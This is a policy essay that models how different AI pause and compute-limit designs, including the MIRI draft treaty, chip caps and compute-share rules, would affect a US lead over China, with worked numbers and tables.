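Even a pause, which sounds easier to agree on than a ceiling or a percentage cut, would require the two governments to decide where each side stops. Each side could freeze at the level it has already reached, both could rise as far as the leader's present level, or both could stop large training runs for a fixed period, whatever their models can do when the pause begins. People call all three "the same pause," but they would affect a six-month lead very differently.

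### Three pauses and a six-month lead

We can compare a pause's effects on a leader and a follower by measuring capability in points, each equal to one month of the leader's ordinary progress. In this example, the leader starts at 6 points and the follower at 0, both normally gain one point a month, and the pause lasts a year.

If each side freezes in place, the leader ends the year at 6 and the follower at 0. The lead is unchanged, and each side has given up twelve months of progress. Journalists might still report that the lead had tripled, because analysts usually measure a lag by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. That figure would grow from six months to eighteen over the year.

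Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries accept a twelve-month ceiling at the leader's present level. The follower keeps working for six months until it catches up, then waits for the other six. It loses six months of progress, while the leader loses twelve. If the pause lasted only three months, the leader would still be three months ahead when it ended.

The effect of stopping large training runs is harder to predict, because developers can also improve their models by testing new methods in small experiments and distilling existing models. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed a similar temporary pause in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group expected some progress to continue, because companies might generate training data early and save it for later, and their engineers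 would keep making models cheaper to run. If the leader still gains *l* points a month during such a stop and the follower gains *f*, the lead after *T* months is 6 − *T*(*f* − *l*). The table uses invented rates of a half and a quarter of a point a month, giving the higher rate first to the follower and then to the leader.

| What happens for twelve months | Leader ends at | Follower ends at | Lead, in months of progress |
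|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Each side freezes in place | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Common ceiling at the leader's present level | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large runs stop, follower gains more from other work | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Large runs stop, leader gains more from other work | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Leader stops alone | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The last row describes no agreement at all, but it is often what people have in mind when they object to a pause.

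### Why a pause might favour the follower

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He also said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the two governments to discuss pacing, points out that his reason is conditional. It would no longer apply if China agreed to pause, though he might still oppose a pause.

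An objection to the leader stopping alone is not yet an objection to both sides stopping. To get from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The follower keeps improving until it reaches the limit.
2. Its improvement does not depend on the leader's.
3. A leader that loses its lead cannot get it back.
4. The follower may cheat.

If all four hold, a pause helps the follower even when both sides sign.

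The follower keeps improving under a pause that sets a common ceiling at the leader's level, but not under one that freezes each side in place. If both sides stop large training runs, nobody can say in advance whether the follower will keep improving. An American critic who accepts the other three premises therefore has a strong case against the common ceiling but a much weaker one against the freeze.

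The claim that a country that loses its lead in AI will not regain it is popular, but its support is weaker than its popularity suggests. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, proposes a mechanism in which an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips let a developer run more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors.

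But compounding favors the side with more chips. If the two sides came out of a common-ceiling pause level, the leader would still have 100 units of compute to the follower's 15, and the process Anthropic describes should start rebuilding the leader's advantage. The AI Futures Project makes a related point, that the United States could speed up again after pausing alone if Chinese dominance looked imminent. The premise is more plausible if capability has a threshold, such as AI that can do AI research without people, and the first side to cross it pulls away for good. A pause that ended just short of such a threshold, with the two sides level, would be a real risk for the leader.

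In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks the prior question of which capabilities a lead is in, how large it is, and how long it lasts. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but doubts that a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. That seems right for a lead of a few months in today's models.

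Either side could cheat during a pause. If the leader is six months ahead when both stop, the follower can draw level by secretly working for six months at its normal speed. If the leader cheats in the same way, its lead doubles to twelve months, and it has more chips to work with. China could also catch up by stealing a finished model, which a limit on training would not forbid. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state, so China might obtain their most capable systems soon after they are built, with or without a pause. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security could eventually leave the United States with a larger lead, because China would have less to steal in the meantime.

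### Why a pause might hold the follower down

Chinese critics, by contrast, mostly object that a freeze in place would make the present ranking binding and require the follower to agree to it. The US Congress made the same complaint about the missile freeze of 1972, when the Soviet Union had more launchers.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run Global Times described his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).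 Gao is not a government official, and he was objecting to American dominance in general, not to a particular pause. The blog post *America First* says that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

The most specific Chinese statement is a post by the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the Center for American Progress, many observers read it as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. In the post, CCTV asks for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and for Washington to prove that any rules bind American companies too. The center thinks the United States has largely met the second demand. Washington had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open models from its unpublished framework for frontier AI.

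A freeze that holds each country at its current level makes it harder to meet the demand for a distinction between threat and competition. It would forbid China to build a model that American companies already run. The Americans should switch theirs off if such a model is too dangerous to exist, and if it is safe enough for them to keep, Beijing can reasonably ask what the limit on China protects besides the American lead. A common ceiling at the leader's level would answer that complaint, but it would let China erase the lead that Washington wants to keep.

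A country short of chips can also hope to catch up by finding methods that need fewer of them, but a ban on large training runs would prevent it from trying those methods at full size. DeepSeek seemed to show in January 2025 that this approach could work, with a model that rivalled the best American ones and that the company said it had trained for $6 million. In an older essay, the AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put the real cost nearer to $1.6 billion, and attributes the success partly to the many chips DeepSeek bought before export controls took hold.

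That essay also argues that talent cannot make up for missing chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, multiplying the supply of top researchers by a thousand makes progress only 25 times faster, so the essay concludes that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times "barely even registers". This looks too strong, because if the same power law holds for smaller increases, four times the talent makes progress nearly twice as fast. The essay's better reason is that methods leak in both directions, so a Chinese discovery would probably reach the United States before long. China would then give up less in a pause than it might appear to, since better methods alone were unlikely to put it ahead.

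The length of the pause may matter more. McGuire expects the gap in chips to widen through 2027, so a short pause would end with China in a weaker position than it has now. The AI Futures Project's essay forecast that China would make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of the controls stayed mediocre, and perhaps only in the late 2030s if it became strict. A two-year pause might therefore suit the United States, while a ten-year pause might suit China because it could end with China supplying its own chips.

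Whether a freeze sets both sides back equally again depends on how the gap between them would have changed without it. Anthropic believes the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and reports that executives at top Chinese developers fear falling further behind for lack of chips. A freeze that holds the US lead at six months would be a very good deal for China if they are right, but a bad one if China was about to catch up.

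*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) projects current trends on two popular indexes that combine many tests into a single score. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never do on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The paper favors Epoch's index because it accounts for how hard each test is, while agent tasks and short coding problems make up well over half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index. The available measurements therefore do little to settle whether China will take the lead, and a government may prefer whichever index suits its plans. Both governments should welcome a freeze in place if Washington fears being overtaken and Beijing fears falling behind, but neither will sign if each believes the forecast that favors its own side.

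### How far Chinese progress depends on American models

The arithmetic so far assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on what the leader does, but Bessent gave a reason to doubt that. About a week after he ruled out a pause, he told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Both statements can be true, but the more Chinese developers rely on copying US models, the less they would gain from a US pause that left them nothing new to copy.

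The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the "raw" American lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group judged that China would slow down because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, but it gave no calculation. Taking a year to make four to eight months of progress means that China would move at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. At half speed, the follower in the worked case would need the whole year to reach a common ceiling, and a leader that stopped alone for a year would end level with the follower instead of six months behind.

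Some of that difference could exist without any copying. A measured lag is the time since the leader had what the follower has now. A catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now, and it is longer than the lag if the leader has recently sped up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates both. It puts Kimi K3, the large open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. But the trends of individual Chinese companies would not match Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, until nearly nine months after that model's April launch, and the national trend would take eleven months. So a catch-up time of about a year is not, by itself, evidence that China depends on American models.

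ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a more explicit estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Based partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, the institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months or so is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measures between Chinese models and the American frontier. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open models is a different comparison.

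The 13-month figure may look too low, because a sixteenfold gap takes about 23 months to cover if the compute in frontier training runs grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. The figures agree if better methods also make each unit of compute about three times as useful every year and both countries get those methods. On that assumption, the follower in the worked case, with its 15 units, would trail by about nine months on chips alone rather than sixteen, and would need to borrow only three months of progress to be six months behind. How much of China's progress seems to come from American models therefore depends heavily on how fast one thinks methods improve.

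ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only part of what a follower gains. It uses the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying behind another. Chinese developers can adopt techniques that Americans have already shown to work, buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, or hear about a promising idea at a party in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7.

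There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. In February Anthropic had attributed 16 million exchanges to Chinese companies, about 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September it reported an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, focused mainly on software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk notes that coding is also where Chinese models come closest to American ones. The accusers all have an interest in the matter, because Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies belong to the rival government. Even an exact count of exchanges would not show how much a model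 learned from them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been cited both for and against the view that Chinese AI progress depends on American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treats it as proof that China can close a gap quickly, but adds that it may also reflect the power of American technology, because Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that the model challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Kimi K3 had just taken first place on one of Arena's coding leaderboards.

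The timing gives him some support. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week before Kimi K3, so Moonshot can hardly have learned much from it, yet Kimi K3 beat it on 19 of 35 tests. However, Moonshot published those results itself and could have learned from earlier American models. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that was not among the 35 tests, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

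Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have also risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. The analyst who noticed this lists other possible explanations: catching up is easier than leading, developers can train specifically for well-known tests, and the comparison includes only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

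*America First* draws the boldest conclusion: if American progress sets the pace for Chinese progress, slowing American models alone would slow both, without a treaty. It acknowledges that this is speculation and says it could be tested by measuring what share of any non-American model's abilities comes from the public abilities of American models. Soon after Kimi K3's release, the independent AI researcher Gavin Leech shared a rough estimate of how much various factors had contributed to the model, but *America First* says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the figures.

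American defences against distillation might soon provide firmer evidence of how much it matters. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent drop in the data distillers collect. If the drop lasts and Chinese models fall further behind, distillation mattered a great deal. ChinaTalk doubts the drop will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and a developer can still see what a coding model does even when its reasoning is hidden.

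A pause would take effect slowly, because the leader's existing models would still be on sale. The follower could keep distilling them until it had learned most of what it could from them. China's dependence on American models would therefore do little to stop it from narrowing the gap in the first months, but much more to stop it from overtaking the United States. This is somewhat reassuring for a leader that pauses alone, if it can accept a smaller lead.

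### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies take more time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then adds common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

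In the other half of his proposal, Amodei asks policymakers to deny China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

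Anthropic explained in May why it wants the United States to lead in AI. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for repression and military advantage, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

This plan depends heavily on the controls on China. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed. After twelve months the two are level, and the slowdown has delayed the leader by only six months. Delaying the leader by a full year takes two years at half speed, by which time the follower is six months ahead. If the follower's speed also halves because it lacks chips and American models to learn from, the six-month lead survives for as long as the slowdown lasts. The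 United States can take an extra year or two and keep its lead only if China slows down by about as much, by agreement or otherwise.

ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead if American developers' inputs were limited, but would probably still be ahead. It suggests that the balance might barely change if American companies only held back finished models for an extra six months, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from.

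The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, whereas an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades. If so, Washington would have to seek Beijing's consent for anything longer than a year, while trying to keep China short of chips. Anthropic believes a larger American lead would give Washington more influence over AI safety in China. The reaction in Global Times suggests it could also make Beijing less likely to believe that safety is the purpose.

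## Limits measured in computing power

Most detailed proposals for slowing AI limit computing power, partly because no better measure is available. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Developers know in advance roughly how many operations a training run will need, and governments can try to count the chips.

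The two governments would still have to choose which quantity to limit. It could be the FLOP in a single training run, the chips each country holds, the share of those chips that developers use to build new models, or the number of new chips each year. An equal limit on one of these quantities can leave the countries very unequal in the others.

### The size of a training run

Suppose each unit of compute in the worked case stands for 1,000 chips of the H100 class, so that the leader has 100,000 and the follower 15,000. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

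leader: 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

follower: 10²⁶ / (15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 16.7 million seconds, or about 193 days.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run makes the two sides' largest runs equal, but the leader can complete twelve of them in a year, while the follower can complete just under two. The leader can use the extra runs to try different designs and keep the best model, or to start again when a run fails.

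Even two runs of the same size may not produce equally good models. If both finish on the same day, the follower had to start 164 days earlier, with older methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, 164 days of progress is worth a factor of about 1.6, so the leader's model would be as good as one trained with 1.6 times the follower's compute. (Developers can change some methods partway through a run, which would narrow the difference.)

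A yearly limit on total training compute would also constrain the number of runs. If each side could use 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which is about the most the follower can use, the leader would reach the limit after 55 days and would have to use its chips for something other than training for the remaining 310.

The follower may also be unable to use everything the cap allows. A developer might not want to commit all its chips to one training run for half a year while methods improve. If neither side trains for longer than 100 days, the leader's largest possible run is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's is about 5.2 × 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁶ would then cut the leader's largest run by more than two-thirds without affecting the follower's. If the follower's runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, as frontier runs have, the cap would begin to limit them after five or six months.

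Washington could respond by asking for a lower cap. A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ would constrain both sides, but it would shrink the leader's largest run by about 86 percent and the follower's by less than 4 percent. The cap would have to be far below what either side can already do to make the follower give up much.

Any of these caps also needs a definition of a training run, because otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and call the next stage a new run. The MIRI draft (written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group) partly prevents this with a separate, lower limit on post-training, meaning any further training of a model after its first large run. The draft does not specify whether several rounds of post-training on one model count together toward that limit, though inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones.

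### Counting chips of different quality

A ceiling on the number of chips would restrict the leader's extra training runs as well as its largest one if all chips performed similarly, but their performance varies widely. The Institute for Progress's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) describes the B30A, which Nvidia wanted to sell to China, as having half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 and more than twelve times that of the weakened H20. A B300 therefore has more than 24 times the performance of an H20, so two countries with 100,000 chips each could differ by that factor in computing power.

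A limit on the speed of each chip fails in the opposite way. The B30A was to cost half as much as the B300, so a buyer could get the same performance for the same money by buying two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American export controls, which use such performance thresholds, do not themselves stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

So an agreement needs a common unit of computing power. The MIRI draft uses the H100-equivalent, with one H100 defined as performing 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, which makes raw speeds hard to compare. The draft therefore also gives the unit in total processing performance (TPP), which is the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit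 numbers, but they are half as long, so the score stays the same.

Without such a rule, the same chips can produce very different comparisons. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares 8,840 exaflops at five American companies with the 300 exaflops that China planned for its national computing network by 2025, a ratio of about 30. (An exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations a second.) The American figure is based on 4,000 trillion operations a second for each H100, the chip's advertised peak on 8-bit numbers when it can skip many of the zeros. With the MIRI draft's figure of 990 trillion, the ratio would be about seven. Which figure is fairer depends on how China counted its 300 exaflops, which CSIS does not say.

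Peak speed is an imperfect guide because memory, networking and software affect how much of it a developer can use. If each Huawei 910C counts as 60 percent of an H100, which is DeepSeek's figure, a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow China about 167,000 of them. At 80 percent, it would allow only 125,000. Each government would therefore gain by rating the other's chips highly and its own poorly, which could be awkward for Washington after Bessent's dismissive remarks about Chinese chips. The two sides could set the rate by running the same training job on each chip, but they would have to repeat the test for every new chip and probably after large software improvements.

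Even the conversion rate between two Nvidia chips is not quite settled. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, says that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20 (FDD (2025)), while McGuire's similar comparison gives more than six. The difference matters little in a policy brief, but under a ceiling the choice of figure would determine how many thousands of chips a country had to switch off.

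The parties must also decide which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which studies how to enforce limits on hardware, explains that an agreement can set its threshold in total FLOP, operations per second or TPP, but must then specify which types of chip to track. The paper considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and gaming cards could be used to break an agreement.

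CSIS argued that the gap between the two countries' national totals of AI chips is not decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the best American models. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The largest American cluster when CSIS wrote had about 100,000 chips, or about 2 percent of the projected Chinese total.

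The comparison somewhat overstates China's capacity, because 1.9 million of its chips were H20s or similar. It would take about 600,000 of those to match 100,000 H100s, and linking so many is harder. But 600,000 is still well within China's total, so a ceiling on all chips would have to be very low to stop the follower from training one frontier model. CSIS expects the total to matter more by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

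### The share of compute for new models

A country can own many chips and use most of them to answer customers' questions, so the AI Futures Project proposes limiting how companies use their compute. Companies would devote at least 70 percent to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group wrote this rule for American companies but says its recommendations for an international agreement are broadly similar.

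| Use of compute | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers (70 percent) | 70 | 10.5 | 59.5 |
| Published safety research (25 percent) | 25 | 3.75 | 21.25 |
| Capability work (5 percent) | 5 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 85 |

As under any proportional rule, the leader still has 6.7 times as much compute for capability work as the follower, but the gap falls from as much as 85 units to 4.25. The rule also limits the size of training runs without setting an explicit cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the leader about 19 months with 5,000 chips and the follower more than ten years with 750.

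Auditors with wide access inside each company would check how it used its chips. The obvious way to cheat is to have a friendly customer use the 70 percent to generate training data and send it back, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Use of the 25 percent is hard to judge because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, and a regulator may not be able to tell which was the aim. Auditors would mostly avoid that question and check that the company had published its results and code. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, to see whether this works, before raising it to 25.

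Publication could help the follower more than the percentages suggest. In modeling the rule, the group assumes that safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In the worked case, the leader's safety research is therefore worth 5 units and the follower's 0.75. If all of it became public, both sides could use all 5.75 units' worth. The leader would then have the benefit of 10.75 units in total and the follower 6.5, so the leader's advantage would shrink from 6.7 times to 1.7. This is an upper limit on the effect, because companies could withhold some code and a follower with few chips could not try everything it read. Still, the leader would be publishing most of the research. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for an international agreement, the group goes further and recommends that companies publish all their AI research, partly because that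 makes checking easier.

The follower could lose in other ways. Suppose the leader used half its compute for capability work before the agreement, and the follower used four-fifths. The leader would go from 50 units to 5, a cut of 90 percent, and the follower from 12 to 0.75, a cut of 94 percent. A developer that gives away its models may also struggle to find enough customers for its own servers, because many users run the models elsewhere. If outside demand used only 5 of the follower's 15 units, the follower could run only about 7 units in total without breaking the 70 percent rule, which would leave 0.36 units for capability work.

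Because the limit is a percentage, it also rises as companies buy more chips. If the leader's total compute grew as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs has, 5 percent of it would equal today's total of 100 units in just over two years. The AI Futures Project notes that a constant percentage causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group would rather go slowly once they are strong. It suggests testing models regularly and adjusting the percentages based on the results.

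If the agreement collapsed, both countries could switch the remaining 95 percent of their compute to capability work, which is 95 units for the leader and 14.25 for the follower. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" because it could produce very fast progress. Its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. A ceiling that reduces the stock of chips leaves less compute to switch to capability work.

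### Chip production

A limit on new chips acts slowly because it doesn't remove existing ones. Suppose the leader has 100 units of chips, the follower has 15, and a quarter of each side's chips wear out every year. If each side may only replace what it loses, the leader buys 25 units a year and the follower 3.75, and their stocks stay the same. If both may instead add 10 units a year, the leader falls to 85 after one year and about 59 after four, while the follower rises to about 21 and then 32. Both eventually approach 40. An equal limit on additions therefore leads to equal stocks, but only if the follower can get 10 units a year.

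Governments would probably have to count chips by who receives them. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mainly in Taiwan, a limit on what each country manufactures at home could leave out much of the American supply while covering all of Huawei's.

Chip production is easier to monitor than chip use. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore track most American chips from a few factories. China is trying to build a separate supply chain, and CSIS expects it to conceal how many chips its factories make and how many of those work. A production limit might therefore be easier to verify in the United States than in China, which already makes far fewer chips.

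### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft combines several of these limits. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, with all their code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each of these runs in writing. According to the article's commentary, the runs need reporting "but not approval", which contradicts the article. Smaller runs would need no permission.

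The draft would also require any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help establish whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Inspectors could also repeat a declared job to see whether it matched the description. If they could not tell whether the chips were training models, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also allows a limit on annual chip production, set high enough to replace old chips and permit modest growth.

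The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, and each would have a veto. The paper estimates that an agreement between only these two countries would last a couple of years before the next developer overtook it, and that they would therefore need to bring in the rest of the world.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would clearly limit both the leader and the follower. With the chips in the worked case, the leader would reach it in seven hours and the follower in less than two days. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so it could not legally train that model again. The leader's largest training run would shrink to about 1/350 of what it could do in 100 days, and the follower's to about 1/50. At the usual growth rate, that would undo about four years of growth for the leader and nearly three for the follower.

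The paper acknowledges that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This applies more to future models than to present ones. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so the best American models would remain ahead for a while. But the United States would lose the chance to turn its extra chips into a larger lead. It might also reveal some of its methods to China, since Chinese inspectors would be present at American training runs and the new agency would share information about those runs with both governments. The paper lists leaks as a risk, and argues that both losses are acceptable because continuing the race could lead to human extinction. A government that does not believe this has much less reason to accept them.

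Beijing would have its own complaint, because the draft's restrictions on research into faster AI chips and better ways to make them would preserve Nvidia's advantage over Huawei. China could buy chips from the United States, since the draft presumes that the agency will approve sales between members. But it could import chipmaking machines only if the executive council agreed unanimously, so Washington could block those imports. China would thus depend on American chip designs for as long as the agreement lasted, and the draft sets no end date. The training limit applies equally to both countries, but the restriction on chip research would burden China more because its chips are worse.

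### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A fixed FLOP cap permits better models each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms triple the value of each operation every year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three years will match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. After five years at this rate, the MIRI draft's much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models that take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now.

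The parties could lower the cap by two-thirds a year to compensate, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half, and Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A schedule of annual reductions would not account for another invention of that size.

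Reductions in the threshold would not be automatic. In the MIRI draft, the head of the new agency can lower the threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. Either government could therefore use its veto to keep a threshold that had become too high. The country that was behind might want to do so if better algorithms were helping it make up for its lack of chips.

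Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself. Their draft covers work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, but exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. They think this is enforceable because only about 5,000 researchers at the top companies can do the work, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that a small team pursuing a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores methods for checking such a ban, warns that publishing these methods could also help people evade it.

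A ban on research would burden the follower more than the leader. CSIS expects China to look for methods that need fewer chips, and a ban would stop the follower from doing so. The leader has plenty of chips whether or not algorithms improve, so the follower could reasonably ask for something in return.

### Undeclared chips

Every limit described so far assumes that both governments know roughly where the chips are. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the group's international plan, audited sites would hold 98.5 percent of chips, and untrackable compute would not become feasible for about ten years. The 1.5 percent outside audited sites would be 1.7 of the 115 units in the worked case.

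But under the allocation rule, the follower has only 0.75 units for capability work. If it held all 1.7 missing units and used them for this work, it would have about 2.5, half the leader's 5. Without an agreement, the same hidden units would raise the follower from 15 to 16.7 and hardly affect the balance. The leader could cheat too, but 1.7 extra units would raise its capability work by only a third. Hidden chips therefore matter more when an agreement permits less compute, especially to the side with fewer declared chips.

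Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range so wide that it is hard to base a limit on it. CSIS's count, which excludes smuggled chips, includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips with about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s. Smuggled chips could add between a third of that amount and three times that amount.

How much this matters depends on the cap. The next table uses the MIRI authors' figures for 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplies them by a hundred for 10²⁶. The authors assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which makes training about two and a half times as fast as in the worked example. The last column gives the date by which they expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

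| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | year 2 |

The last date does not fit the treaty text, which gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the limit. According to the proposal, intelligence services can probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s, might be able to locate clusters of 1,000, and would likely have real difficulty locating clusters of fewer than 100.

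CSIS is less optimistic about detecting large data centres. It suggests that China could put them in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where other heavy users would disguise the electricity demand, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years later. Scher and colleagues also considered smelters, and propose inspecting all of them because a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. Inspections are probably necessary, since electricity use alone may not reveal much. At their figure of 700 watts per H100, 10,000 chips use 7 megawatts before cooling, while a large smelter uses hundreds.

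The MIRI draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, but the executive council must approve every one by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. The draft also relies on whistleblowers and each government's spies, who do not need the council's permission.

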